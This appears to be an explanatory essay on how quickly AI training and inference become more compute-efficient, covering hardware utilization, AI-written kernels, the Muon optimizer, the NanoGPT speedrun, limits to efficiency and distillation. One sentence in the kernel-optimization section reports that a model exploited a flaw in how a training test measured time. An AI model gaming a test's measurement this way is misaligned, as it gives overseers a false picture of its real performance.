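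On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the cost fell by a factor of 5.3 a year. For open-weight models, which any company can download and offer, it fell by a factor of 4.6. Competition should keep the prices of these models close to the cost of running them, so their price decline is better evidence of technical progress. Dividing the open-weight figure by the improvement in hardware, about 1.4 times a year, leaves a factor of 3.2 a year for software, with a 90% interval of 1.5 to 6.8. Tadepalli writes this as 1.17 log points, the natural logarithm of 3.2.

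The result depends heavily on which models are included. With all 72 open-model data points instead of the 35 that pass the filter, the hardware-adjusted cost appears to rise by about 18% a year, although the interval includes a fall. Gundlach and colleagues argue that many of the excluded models were built for other goals, such as speed. That is reasonable, but keeping only models that improved on price or score also makes the data more likely to show improvement. On a test of competition mathematics, the software rate is 3.3 with the filter and 1.9 without it.

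The GPQA Diamond figure makes up half of Tadepalli's pool. The other half is an equal mix of the 2024 estimate for language models (0.99 log points), an estimate for image recognition (0.92) and an estimate limited to improvements that work equally well at every scale (0.09). Without that last figure, the pooled estimate would be about 3 times a year instead of 2.5.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three figures that imply halving times of six to eight months: Epoch AI's estimate for training, the Price of Progress estimate of about 3× a year for inference, and a guess of about 4× a year by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Their similarity does little to confirm any of them, because the first two measure different things and the third is a guess.

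Developers can reduce the compute needed for inference by training a smaller model for longer. Tadepalli cites an estimate that cutting inference compute tenfold this way takes 10 to 100 times as much training compute. With a fixed stock of chips, some of the apparent progress in inference therefore comes from using compute that could have gone to experiments.

### From frontier rates to the cost of an experiment

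Most of these rates describe the compute used in a released model's own training run, and they usually omit the compute used to generate its training data or to train a stronger model that it learned from. For an experiment that divides its compute equally between training and rollouts, the efficiency gain lies between the training and inference rates. If training became 10 times as efficient in a year and inference 3.2 times, the experiment would need about a fifth of its former compute, a gain of 4.8 times.

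Some methods also save less compute at the small scale of most experiments. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) puts the gain over about a decade at roughly 3,360-fold for the largest runs, but perhaps only 20-fold for runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP. Hardware improved about 32-fold over a similar period. If the paper's estimates are right, a 1% efficiency gain at the frontier corresponded to a gain of only about 0.4% in the smallest experiments. The $270 training run described earlier used about 12,000 times as much compute as a run of 10¹⁶ FLOP, so the gain for an ordinary experiment probably lies between 20-fold and 3,360-fold.

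## Getting more work from the same chips, and where that ends

In most training runs, chips work far below their peak speed because they wait for data, for other chips or for a failed job to restart. Better code can recover part of that time, but it cannot push a chip past its peak, so these gains have a limit that is easy to calculate.

### How much of a chip's speed training uses

Hardware utilization, which engineers call model FLOP utilization or MFU, compares the speed of a run with the fastest speed the chips allow:

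hardware utilization = (tokens per second × FLOP per token) ÷ peak FLOP per second

FLOP per token is roughly six times the number of active parameters, as in the rule for training compute. If a program repeats some calculations to save memory, the repeats slow the run but do not count towards this figure, so they lower the run's utilization.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a recent training run in unusual detail. Beam has 23.4 billion active parameters, so each training token takes about 1.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP. Each chip used in the run peaks at 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and could in theory process 16,000 tokens per second. At the reported utilization of 21%, it processed about 3,400.

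Monitoring software often shows "GPU utilization" instead, which records whether a chip is busy at all. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) points out that GPU utilization can stay high while MFU falls, because a chip that is moving data counts as busy.

Two 2024 runs, Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-V3, serve as a historical comparison. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) gives the range that Meta reported for Llama 3.1. The figure for DeepSeek-V3 follows from the 2.66 million chip-hours that DeepSeek reported for training a model with 37 billion active parameters on 14.8 trillion tokens. The recent figures for NVIDIA come from *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026), and The Information reported xAI's from an internal memo.

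| Training work | Year | Hardware utilization |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (historical) | 2024 | 38–43% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (historical) | 2024 | About 35% |
| 608 jobs by an NVIDIA research group | 2025 | 25% on average |
| NVIDIA's large internal clusters | Published 2026 | About 20% on average |
| Beam, pre-training | 2026 | 21%, or 18% including slow periods after restarts |
| Beam, later training with a 512,000-token context | 2026 | 7.7% |
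| xAI, with around 500,000 chips | 2026 | About 11% |

Pedersen and colleagues describe 35–50% as the healthy range. A researcher at a rival of xAI told The Information that most developers struggle to exceed 40%.

The lower recent figures do not necessarily mean worse engineering. Llama 3.1's chips did about 400 trillion useful operations per second and Beam's did about 470 trillion, but the peak speed of the newer chips is more than twice as high. Utilization also depends on which peak is used. DeepSeek did much of its arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, and its utilization was only about 17% when measured against the chip's 8-bit peak. Some reported figures are wrong. One NVIDIA job appeared to run at 54% until the team found that its software was counting calculations the model did not perform. The corrected figure was 18%.

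### Where the time goes

A chip can multiply numbers much faster than its main memory can deliver them. Multiplying large matrices uses each number many times, so memory can keep up. Simpler steps, such as rescaling every value, use each number once, so the arithmetic units are idle during most of each step. Attention, the step in which a language model compares each token with the others, has the same problem if the program stores a score for every pair of tokens. A text of 32,768 tokens has about a billion pairs, and the model repeats the comparison many times in each layer.

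Experiments on small models also tend to waste more of a chip's arithmetic, because chips process matrices in blocks of fixed size and fill incomplete blocks with zeros. Pedersen and colleagues found that this padding adds only 2–3% to the arithmetic on average for matrices at least 4,096 numbers wide whose dimensions suit the blocks. Below a width of 512, it can add more than 50%.

Large runs lose more time to communication, since thousands of chips have to exchange results at every training step. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook-style guide, says one common type of exchange takes 10–15% of the time on 64 chips. Developers also often divide a model's layers among groups of chips that work like stations on an assembly line. The last group sits idle until the first piece of work reaches it, and the first group finishes early. With p groups and m pieces of work, the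 idle share of the time is (p − 1) ÷ (m + p − 1), which is 20% for four groups and twelve pieces. An experiment on a single chip avoids both kinds of lost time.

Failures are another problem of scale, because one broken chip can stop the whole run. Beam's pre-training used 6,144 chips for 21.9 days and recovered from 103 interruptions, about one every five hours. Training typically took ten minutes to resume and another 34 to get back to 90% of normal speed. Only 77% of the total time went into training steps that the finished model kept, although the lost time includes 1.7 days when the company used the chips for something else. At the average utilization of 18%, this means about 14% of the chips' peak arithmetic over the period contributed to the model. Towards the end, fixes by Reflection's engineers raised the productive share of the time to 92%.

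Chips sit unused between experiments while researchers study the results and decide what to run next, which The Information gives as a reason for low utilization in training. Mistakes can also go unnoticed for longer in small runs, because few teams measure their efficiency. Pedersen and colleagues describe a robotics laboratory where someone had left a debugging option switched on in the shared code. The option slowed an experiment on 256 chips until the team removed it, which raised utilization 2.5-fold.

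### Ways to raise utilization

A kernel is a program that performs one operation on a chip. Engineers can fuse several operations into one kernel, so that intermediate results stay in the chip's small, fast internal memory instead of going to main memory and back. FlashAttention, a widely used family of attention kernels, processes text in blocks and never stores the full table of attention scores. According to *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026), each new version had a reported speedup of 1.5 to 2 times over its predecessor. Only part of this gain is available on a fixed stock of chips, because engineers wrote the third and fourth versions for new generations of hardware.

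Better kernels help runs of every size, but they could help experiments with unusual designs the most. *SOLAR* (2026) calculates the shortest time a chip could take to run a piece of AI code. Ordinary code in PyTorch, the standard programming library for AI research, took 4.3 times that minimum on single operations and 55 times on a set of complete networks. A researcher who invents a new operation usually starts with code like this.

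The lack of a working kernel can also rule out a design. Early versions of Reflection's Beam used an attention layout, but the newest FlashAttention kernel had a correctness problem with that layout on the company's new chips. Reflection switched to a layout that more kernels supported, which let its experiments resume sooner.

Overlapping communication with calculation, so that chips send one set of results while calculating the next, mainly helps frontier runs and the larger experiments. In Beam's training, one kernel took up so much of each chip that the communication software had to wait for it. Replacing that kernel shortened every training step by 10%. Reflection also kept the heaviest data exchanges within a rack, where the links are nearly twenty times as fast as those between racks.

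Lower-precision numbers can speed up both kinds of run. Most training uses 16 bits for each number, and a chip that supports 8-bit numbers can process up to twice as many per second. Some recent chips double the speed again with 4-bit numbers, but NVIDIA's H100 does not support 4-bit numbers. On large matrix multiplications, Pedersen and colleagues measured a speedup of about 1.8 times from 16 to 8 bits and 1.9 times from 8 to 4. The speedups were smaller for small matrices.

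Lower precision may not speed up a complete training run. The same team monitored a run on 6,144 chips that normally mixed 4-bit, 8-bit and 16-bit numbers. When the run switched to 16-bit numbers alone for debugging, its speed stayed about the same, presumably because something other than arithmetic was limiting it. Lower precision also increases rounding errors, which can harm the model. Reflection used 16 bits for most of Beam's training and 32 bits for the most sensitive steps. Experiments in lower precision than the final run save compute, but it is less certain that their results will carry over.

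Scheduling, the assignment of jobs to chips, matters most when a laboratory runs many small jobs. Beam's training used 64 of the 72 chips in each rack. The other eight were spares that ran interruptible, low-priority work until needed. Small experiments suit these spares because they need few chips and lose little when they stop. Placement also matters for larger jobs. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, scattering a job at random across a 512-chip cluster can make it two to three times slower.

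### Kernels and schedules written by AI

Experts have traditionally needed months to write a first-rate kernel, and the effort pays off only for code that will run on many chips. If chips rent for $2 an hour, a 10% saving is worth at least $17 million on a training run the size of GPT-4.5's, but only $27 on the small run described earlier. If AI systems can do the work cheaply, a laboratory can afford to tune the code for its experiments too.

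Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) introduced a system that improves programs by repeated trial and selection. Engineers supply a program and an automatic test that scores it. Two Gemini models propose changes, a fast one to generate many ideas and a stronger one to generate better ones. The system tests each new program, stores it in a database, and picks programs from that database as starting points for the next round.

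AlphaEvolve made a matrix-multiplication kernel used in training Gemini 23% faster, but this reduced Gemini's training time by only 1%. The kernel must therefore have taken up about 5% of the training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than that. AlphaEvolve also sped up a FlashAttention kernel by up to 32.5%.

Its scheduling work produced a short formula for Borg, the system that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres. VentureBeat reports that the formula reduces "stranded resources", such as idle processors on a machine whose memory is full. The formula recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide, which jobs of any size can then use.

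Gains can be much larger on code that specialists have not already tuned. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an update a year later, reports that the payments firm Klarna used the system to double the training speed of one of its largest models.

Research on AI-written kernels in 2026 follows the same pattern. In *AVO*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026) let a coding agent work for seven days on an attention kernel for NVIDIA's B200 chip. The agent explored more than 500 ideas and produced 40 versions. The last was up to 3.5% faster than NVIDIA's own kernel and up to 10.5% faster than FlashAttention-4, both of which had taken experts months. It reached about three quarters of the chip's peak speed, so little room for improvement remains. On a newer, less tuned type of attention, the method gave speedups of up to 4.1 times over an existing kernel.

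*MaxKernel* (Wang, Cai et al., 2026) tested Google's agents on 50 tasks for the company's own AI chips. The agents planned a kernel, wrote it, checked its output against a fixed set of tests, and used timing data to plan the next version. The best of five parallel attempts was on average 1.62 times as fast as the standard compiler's code. On eight operations with human-written kernels, the agents' kernels were about 15% faster.

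The strongest result so far is in *CompoundingKernel* (Dumoulin, 2026). The system received 235 problems and no example kernels. By November it ranked first on three public leaderboards of *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a benchmark that scores kernels against hardware limits. On the 209 problems that count towards the public rankings, its kernels were 4.4 times as fast as the reference code.

Dumoulin ran more than a thousand agents at once and found that the rate of reliable measurements limited the search more than the number of agents did. A kernel has to run on a real chip before anyone knows how fast it is, so kernel research faces a small version of the compute objection. The reply to that objection also applies here, since one software fix let the same system test 3.6 times as many kernels in a given time.

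Results on code from real products have been less impressive. *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (2026) took 30 operations from the records of a working cluster, and the six coding agents it tested in July reached at most about 10% of the hardware limit. Together AI tested models on kernels that move data directly between chips, which matter most for frontier runs. The models solved under a third of the 87 problems, and fewer than a quarter of those solutions beat the simple baseline. Developers have since replaced the models used in both tests, but the results suggest that AI systems learned to tune single-chip code, which small experiments use, before they could tune the code that connects the chips in a large run.

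Some tests have produced far larger speedups. *Claude Mythos Preview*, a summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model, lists a 399-fold speedup on a kernel-optimization test and a 52-fold speedup on a test of accelerating a small network's training. A skilled engineer needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speedup on the training test, according to *Anthropic Mythos Preview internal data*. The gain depends on how slow the original code was, and a laboratory's standard experiment code is unlikely to be as slow as the code these tests start with. The summary also reports that the model exploited a flaw in how a training test measured time.

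### The ceiling

Perfect code can speed up a run by at most a factor of 1 divided by the run's current utilization. Halving the precision of every number can at most double the speed again.

| Utilization at the start | Gain from reaching 50% | Gain from reaching 100% | Reaching 100% and halving precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% (a well-tuned run on older chips) | 1.25× | 2.5× | 5× |
| 21% (Beam's pre-training) | 2.4× | 4.8× | 9.5× |
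| 15% (an untuned experiment) | 3.3× | 6.7× | 13.3× |

Real training cannot reach 100%, because chips will always spend some time waiting for memory and communication. The 50% column, the top of NVIDIA's healthy range, is a more realistic target. Precision also cannot go much lower, since a 4-bit number can take only 16 values and a 2-bit number only four.

The table suggests that experiments can gain more than frontier runs, but only if their utilization really is lower, and the evidence for that is mixed. Among the 608 NVIDIA jobs, the six smallest ran on eight chips each and averaged 29% utilization, while the nine largest, on 5,888 chips, averaged 14%. All the jobs used the same professionally maintained training software, so they probably show small runs at their best. Quick tests of new designs are likely to do worse, for the reasons given above. These tests have much more to gain than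 a frontier run at 40%, but perhaps no more than a run like Beam's, which also lost time to restarts.

Either way, the gain happens once. If a laboratory raises the utilization of its experiments from 15% to 50% and gets the full benefit of halving precision, it can run 6.7 times as many experiments on the same chips. That equals about 21 months of progress if efficiency grows 3 times a year, or 10 months if it grows 10 times a year. With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.45 for compute, the pace of software progress rises by a factor of about 2.3.

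The laboratory can keep running the extra experiments, but their number stops growing while further progress gets harder. If the returns to software research are the same as in the earlier example (r = 1.5) and nothing else changes in labour or experiments, the pace of progress falls back to its original level once software has become another 3.6 times as efficient. Some kernel work after that point only prevents losses, because each new model design needs new kernels to run as fast as the old one. The number of experiments can keep growing on the same chips only if each experiment needs fewer calculations.

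## Learning more from each calculation

Learning efficiency is the capability a model gains per unit of computation. Laboratories raise it by changing the model's design, the rule that adjusts its parameters, or how it works through its training text. An upper limit on these gains is harder to calculate than one on utilization.

### Designs, schedules and repeated text

An ordinary "dense" network uses every parameter to process each token. A mixture-of-experts model splits much of each layer into many small networks, called experts, and a routing step picks a few for each token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but activates only 37 billion per token, so its training takes about an eighteenth of the arithmetic that a dense model of the same total size would need. The gain is smaller than that, because the dense model would learn more from the same text. The chips also have to store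 all the parameters and pass tokens to whichever chip holds the chosen experts, which lowers utilization.

The learning rate sets the size of each adjustment to the parameters. Large steps speed up learning but overshoot, so training usually ends with small ones. Many older schedules shrink the steps gradually over the whole planned length of the run. A run stopped halfway is a poor guide to a run planned at half the length, because its steps are still large. A laboratory that wants results for 1, 2, 3 and 4 billion tokens therefore has to train four separate models, using 10 billion tokens in total. Newer schedules keep the rate constant and lower it only at the end, say over the last fifth of the run. The laboratory can then train one model at the constant rate and branch off a short final phase for each length, using 5.2 billion tokens in total. This helps experiments much more than frontier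 runs, which need only one length.

Repeating text wastes compute if fresh text is available, since a model learns less from each further pass. OpenAI probably trained GPT-2, its 2019 language model, on the same text about ten times. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, an analysis of small-scale training records, estimates that a 2024 replication of the largest GPT-2 needed a third as many operations as the original, because it used better text and repeated it less.

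When fresh text is scarce, developers instead need models to learn more from the same text. In Q Labs' NanoGPT Slowrun competition, entrants train on a fixed set of 100 million tokens and try to reach the lowest loss. One track has no compute limit, so its winning methods may save data by using more computation and would not necessarily reduce the compute that experiments need.

### What the Muon optimizer changes

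An optimizer is the rule that turns measured errors into adjustments. For every parameter, the training program calculates a gradient, which shows how the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly. AdamW, the usual optimizer for language models, scales the step for each parameter separately. Muon, which dates from October 2024, works on whole matrices, the rectangular tables of numbers that hold most of a model's parameters. Jordan (2024), in *Modded-NanoGPT*, gives the code. Each training step has four parts:

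1. Calculate the gradient for each matrix, as any optimizer does.
2. Average it with the gradients from recent steps, which smooths out noise.
3. Even out the averaged matrix. Any matrix can be broken down into independent directions, each with its own strength, and in a gradient a few directions are usually far stronger than the rest. Muon brings all the strengths close to 1.
4. Multiply the result by the learning rate and subtract it from the model's matrix.

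The third part is what sets Muon apart. Calculating the directions exactly would be too slow, so Muon uses matrix multiplications, which chips do quickly. It scales the matrix so that no strength is above 1, then applies a formula five times that replaces each strength s with

3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵

After five rounds, a direction that started with a strength of 0.5 ends at about 0.77, and one that started fifty times weaker, at 0.01, ends at about 0.70. A common explanation for Muon's success is that the weak directions carry useful but rare patterns, which would otherwise take many more steps to learn.

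Jordan reports that Muon uses training data about 1.5 times as efficiently as Adam, the method AdamW is based on, when training a model with 124 million parameters, and adds less than 2% to the training time. The first timed run with Muon showed a smaller gain, with training time falling from 31.4 minutes to 24.9, a speedup of 1.26 times. Contributors later divided Muon's extra arithmetic among the eight chips, which cut the training time at that point by another 14%.

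### Optimizers against well-tuned baselines

Papers that introduce new optimizers often claim speedups of 1.4 to 2 times over AdamW. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) tested ten optimizers, tuning each one's settings separately. The best, including Muon, were about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on models with 100 million parameters but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. In many earlier comparisons, the new optimizer had better settings than the old one. Others were made partway through training, when the ranking can still change as the learning rate falls.

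Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) also found small gains with the model and data held fixed. Two AI coding agents could change only the optimizer, the schedules, the starting values and some other settings. They carried out about 10,000 training runs in two weeks, using 14,000 chip-hours. Their best result reached the target loss in 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the 2,990 needed by the best human recipe.

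People then found larger improvements. *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, Prime Intellect's later comparison of 18 models on the same task, gives percentages that imply a starting recipe of 3,290 steps and a human record of 2,600, a 1.27-fold gain. The best AI agent, running Claude Fable 5, reached 2,726 steps after nearly nine days.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

These optimizer tests grew out of the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. The speedrun is useful evidence on the feedback loop because each experiment is itself a training run, so every record reduces the compute everyone needs for the next experiment.

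Since May 2024, every entry has had to reach the same target, a loss of 3.28 on held-out web text, using eight H100 chips. Results vary by chance, so entrants must submit enough runs to show, at the 1% significance level, that their average loss meets the target. The first time was 45 minutes, from researcher Andrej Karpathy's replication of the smallest GPT-2. *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) reports the latest time, 6.7 seconds.

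| Date | Record time | Runs per GPU-hour | Multiple of the first record |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 minutes | 0.17 | 1 |
| January 2025 | 3.0 minutes | 2.5 | 15 |
| March 2026 | 86 seconds | 5.3 | 32 |
| Before Brunborg's record | 39.9 seconds | 11 | 68 |
| October 28, 2026 | 6.7 seconds | 67 | 403 |

At $2 per chip-hour, the price of a run has fallen from $12 to three cents. But the 403-fold multiple overstates how much cheaper research on small models has become, partly because the last sixfold gain came from a table that records which token most often follows each short sequence. Brunborg built the table from 37 billion tokens of text, using the computer's ordinary processors, which had been mostly idle while the graphics chips trained the model. The model receives these likely continuations as extra input and learns how much weight to give them. On famous passages that occur only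 a few times in the text, such as lines from *Moby-Dick*, the loss falls from between 3.4 and 4.6 to below 0.2.

The combined system meets the target, but the network itself has learned less than one that reaches a loss of 3.28 on its own. A researcher testing whether a new attention design works would probably choose an older recipe. The 39.9-second record also relied partly on a large table of token sequences. The previous record, 67.6 seconds, was a 40-fold speedup, which is a safer figure for an ordinary training run.

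The official time also omits preparation. According to Jordan, the code took around five minutes to compile in early 2025 the first time someone ran it. If every new idea still needs a fresh compilation of that length, an experiment now takes about 307 seconds in all, and the saving since 2024 is closer to tenfold than to 400-fold. Shortening only the timed part would then barely increase the number of ideas a contributor can test.

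### Fewer calculations or faster ones

Most of the speedup up to early 2026 came from learning efficiency. By early 2025, training needed 0.73 billion tokens instead of 10 billion, a 13.7-fold reduction, and ran 15 times as fast. If the work per token stayed about the same, the chips did useful arithmetic only 1.1 times as fast. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* used AI models to estimate the number of operations behind each record into 2026, and it also attributes a factor of about 1.1 to everything other than the reduction in operations.

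Engineering still mattered. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists rough savings for individual changes in 2025, which add up to 19 seconds from machine-learning ideas and 9 seconds from engineering. The engineering changes include a faster attention kernel and loading data in the background. Little of this appears in the overall figure, possibly because other changes made the chips less efficient. Smaller batches and unusual layers reduce the number of operations but are harder to run at full speed. Karpathy's original code was also already well optimized, which left less to gain.

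The estimates predate the two latest records, which are harder to classify. The 39.9-second record combined two speed improvements (8-bit arithmetic and less delay in launching each training step) with changes to what the model calculates. Brunborg's hints use idle hardware, but they do so to improve predictions.

### Where the ideas came from

In April 2026, METR (2026) classified the 77 records that 36 contributors had submitted up to March. It used an AI coding tool to help grade each idea's originality and identify whether contributors had imported it unchanged from elsewhere, adapted it or invented it for the speedrun.

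| Origin of the idea | Contribution to the 31-fold speedup |
|---|---|
| Imported | 6.7× |
| Adapted | 3.0× |
| Invented | 1.6× |

The contributions multiply, so the gain of about 21-fold from shallow and moderate ideas leaves only about 1.5-fold of the total for deep ideas and breakthroughs. One entry cut the time by 30% mainly by switching to a newly released attention library. Muon was the only invention among the first 20 records, but a third of the later records were inventions. Outside the competition, the developers of the large models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 also adopted Muon.

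Much of the early progress therefore came from research that others had already done. Runs that used less compute helped contributors combine those ideas, but the speedrun's own experiments did not produce the whole 31-fold gain. The speedrun could not have kept up its early pace once known techniques ran low.

Four records credited an AI agent alongside a person. METR rated the ideas behind these records as shallow to moderate, and all were imported or adapted. One agent, Station, noticed that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting for months, which the human contributors had missed. METR cautions that recent human records are similar, and that nobody disclosed how much compute the agents used or how often they failed. Four successes are too few to show whether agents have shallower ideas than people.

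### Whether cheaper runs brought faster records

The record time fell 15-fold in the first eight months, then only 2.1-fold in the next fourteen, even though each run now took much less compute. It fell nearly 13-fold in the seven months to late October 2026. In August, before the latest records, METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) found no clear change in the trend. Progress had been slow for most of 2025, then became regular from September, possibly because contributors were using AI without saying so.

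The best evidence is about how much labour each gain took. In July, METR (2026) interviewed two contributors with 25 records between them and had an AI model estimate the work behind every entry. The interviews and the model's estimates were both consistent with about 16 hours of labour per 1% improvement, and this figure showed no clear trend as the record fell from 3 minutes to 1.5. METR used it to estimate how much money can usefully be spent on an AI agent before the money is better spent on people.

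METR infers from the steady labour cost that ideas were hardly getting harder to find, so β in the model of the feedback loop was close to zero. But the cost of a run halved over the same period. If cheaper runs made contributors more productive, ideas must have become harder to find fast enough to cancel the benefit. The growth rate in the model is proportional to A^(λbθ − β) when labour is constant, so steady progress means that β equals λbθ. β would be 0.45 with Greenblatt's exponent of 0.45 for compute, full pass-through and λ = 1.

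The interviews suggest that compute mattered less than that. Each contributor had spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on chips across all their records, usually testing on a single chip before a final run on eight. One said, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." If so, making runs even cheaper would do little to speed up human contributors. Prime Intellect's agents had far more compute, and their 10,000 runs in May brought a gain of only 2%.

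The speedrun is therefore weak evidence that the loop accelerates research, although it shows the first half of the loop very clearly. Its runs cost so little that labour was the scarce input from early on. A laboratory testing larger models has more to gain from cheaper runs, but it may also find it harder to make its ideas work at that size. When Jordan scaled up the October 2024 recipe to 1.5 billion parameters, it matched GPT-2 for $233 instead of $576, a 2.5-fold gain.

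Progress on models of fixed, modest size has also been slower over the longer record than the frontier estimates suggest. Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy's calculation that training the largest GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019 and $73 in January 2026, a 600-fold drop. Peak computing power became about 11 times cheaper between the hardware used in 2019 and the H100, according to *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*. That leaves a gain of about 55 times from better software and data, or 1.8 times a year.

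### How far learning efficiency could go

Like utilization, learning efficiency must have a limit, but estimates of it differ by many orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden estimate in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) that AI software will be 6 to 16 orders of magnitude from its effective limits when AI first fully automates AI research, so training could become between a million and ten quadrillion times as efficient.

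They reach this range in two stages, with human learning as the midpoint. They assume that training the first fully automated researcher takes 10²⁸ FLOP and a human brain performs the equivalent of 10²⁴ FLOP over a lifetime of learning. If the system is about as capable as a human expert, its training is 10,000 times less efficient than human learning. Because both numbers are uncertain, they widen the estimate from four orders of magnitude to a range of two to six.

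They then guess how much better than human learning software could become.

| Possible improvement on human learning | Guessed gain |
|---|---|
| Much more data relative to the size of the brain | 10–100,000× |
| Studying only relevant material | 3–10× |
| Better-presented material | 3–300× |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3–100× |
| Combining the best of natural human variation | 3–10× |
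| A better learning algorithm than evolution found | 3–30× |
| Direct communication between copies | 3–10× |

Multiplying the guesses gives 4 to 14 orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden cut the upper figure to 10 because some of the gains may overlap. Adding the first stage gives a total of 6 to 16.

The largest estimated gain comes from comparing the brain with language models. Scaling research suggests training a model on about 20 tokens per parameter. The brain has perhaps 10¹⁴ connections, but by the paper's count it takes in only about 10⁹ pieces of data in thirty years, or one per second. A smaller brain with far more experience might therefore reach the same ability with much less computation. This estimate treats a connection as a parameter and a second of experience as a token, although the eyes and ears deliver far more information than one token each second. The paper also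 notes that the brain may follow a different scaling rule.

Other parts of the estimate are just as uncertain. The 10²⁴ figure leaves out evolution, which shaped the brain before any individual began to learn. The estimate also multiplies seven guesses together, which multiplies their errors. Better communication between copies would make a team more capable without necessarily reducing the compute needed to train any member. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that estimating the distance to the limit involves a lot of guesswork and that the gains they envisage would far exceed any on record. The largest example they found was a hundredfold improvement in training efficiency for GPT-2 over three years. They also report that Erdil and Barnett doubt that a software intelligence explosion would last for more than one order of magnitude.

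A distant limit may also matter less than the range suggests, because progress could slow long before reaching it. In Davidson and Houlden's model, the returns to research fall steadily to zero as software approaches the limit, and progress accelerates only while the returns are above 1. Their median estimate of the initial returns is 1.2 with experiment compute fixed. If the limit is 11 orders of magnitude away, the middle of their range, the returns drop below 1 after software has improved by less than two orders of magnitude.

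Davidson and Houlden's estimate is also limited to how much more capable a model could become with the same training compute. They explicitly do not estimate how far compute could fall for a model of fixed capability, which determines how little compute a standard small experiment could need. Those reductions could reach a limit much sooner, since even a training run that needs almost no arithmetic still has to compile its code, load its data and measure the result.

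## Distillation and better data as compute borrowed from stronger models

A small model needs much less training to reach a given level of capability if it learns from a stronger model's output instead of raw web text. The stronger model can write answers, grade the small model's attempts, or select and rewrite the text that the small model trains on. Published figures for training compute usually leave out the stronger model's share, so part of what looks like more efficient algorithms is compute already used on the stronger model.

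### How distillation works

In ordinary training, the text supplies one correct next token at each position. In distillation, a "teacher" model, usually larger, gives the "student" a fuller target:

1. The teacher reads a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token.
2. The student reads the same passage and does the same.
3. The training program measures the difference between the two sets of probabilities and adjusts the student's parameters to reduce it. The teacher's parameters stay fixed.

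*DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT* (Sanh, Debut and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a sentence that starts "I think this is the beginning of a beautiful". The teacher model, Google's BERT, rated "day" and "life" as the most likely next words and gave lower probabilities to others, such as "future" and "story". A real text contains only one of these words, but the student model learns from the probabilities of all of them.

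A simpler method is to have the teacher write complete answers, including its reasoning, and train the student on them like any other text. Because this requires only the teacher's text, a developer can do it even with a competitor's model that reveals no probabilities. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), about 4 billion tokens of output are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from 2025.

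DistilBERT, the student in the 2019 work, had 66 million parameters to BERT's 110 million and kept 97% of BERT's score on a set of language tests. Epoch AI's essay on software progress cites it as needing only 3% of BERT's training compute, but that figure matches the paper's comparison with RoBERTa, a later model that took about 24,600 chip-hours to train, against DistilBERT's 720. Part of the saving came from reusing BERT's own training, because Sanh and colleagues copied every second layer of BERT into DistilBERT before training it. Starting from random values instead lowered DistilBERT's score by 3.7 points, more than the 2.5 points that separated it from BERT.

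A student model trained only on a teacher's answers gets no practice recovering from its own mistakes. On-policy distillation, reviewed in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026), trains the student on its own attempts instead. In the method described in Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, the student generates an attempt at a problem, and the teacher calculates in one pass the probability it would have assigned to each token. Training then makes the student less likely to generate the tokens to which the teacher gave a low probability.

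In one example, the student treats a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic, without accounting for melting. The teacher gives low probabilities to the phrases that begin the mistaken reasoning, so training corrects the source of the error. The teacher gives the wrong final answer a high probability because it follows predictably from the preceding text.

Ordinary reinforcement learning gives one score for the whole attempt, so it takes many more attempts to find such an error. Thinking Machines cites results for an 8-billion-parameter model in the Qwen3 family, from the Chinese company Alibaba. Reinforcement learning brought the model to 67.6% on AIME 2024, a school mathematics competition, in 17,920 chip-hours, while on-policy distillation brought it to 74.4% in 1,800 chip-hours.

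### Counting the teacher's compute

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, split the total compute into three parts. With the approximations used earlier for training and running a model, it is

total compute ≈ 6 × student parameters × student tokens + 2 × teacher parameters × student tokens + 6 × teacher parameters × teacher tokens

The first term is the student's training, the second is the teacher's work on the student's text, and the third is the teacher's own training.

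In an example with invented numbers, a student model with 1 billion parameters trains on 20 billion tokens using distillation from a teacher model, and becomes as capable as it would after 100 billion tokens of ordinary training. The teacher has 7 billion parameters and trained on 140 billion tokens.

- The student's training takes 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, the same as the $270 run described earlier.
- The teacher's predictions for the student's text take 2.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP.
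- The teacher's own training took 5.9 × 10²¹ FLOP.
- Ordinary training to the same level would take 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

Distillation looks like a fivefold gain in efficiency if we count only the student's training run. The next table gives the total compute required if the laboratory has to train the teacher first. The last column assumes that all the students train on the same text, so the laboratory can store and reuse the teacher's predictions.

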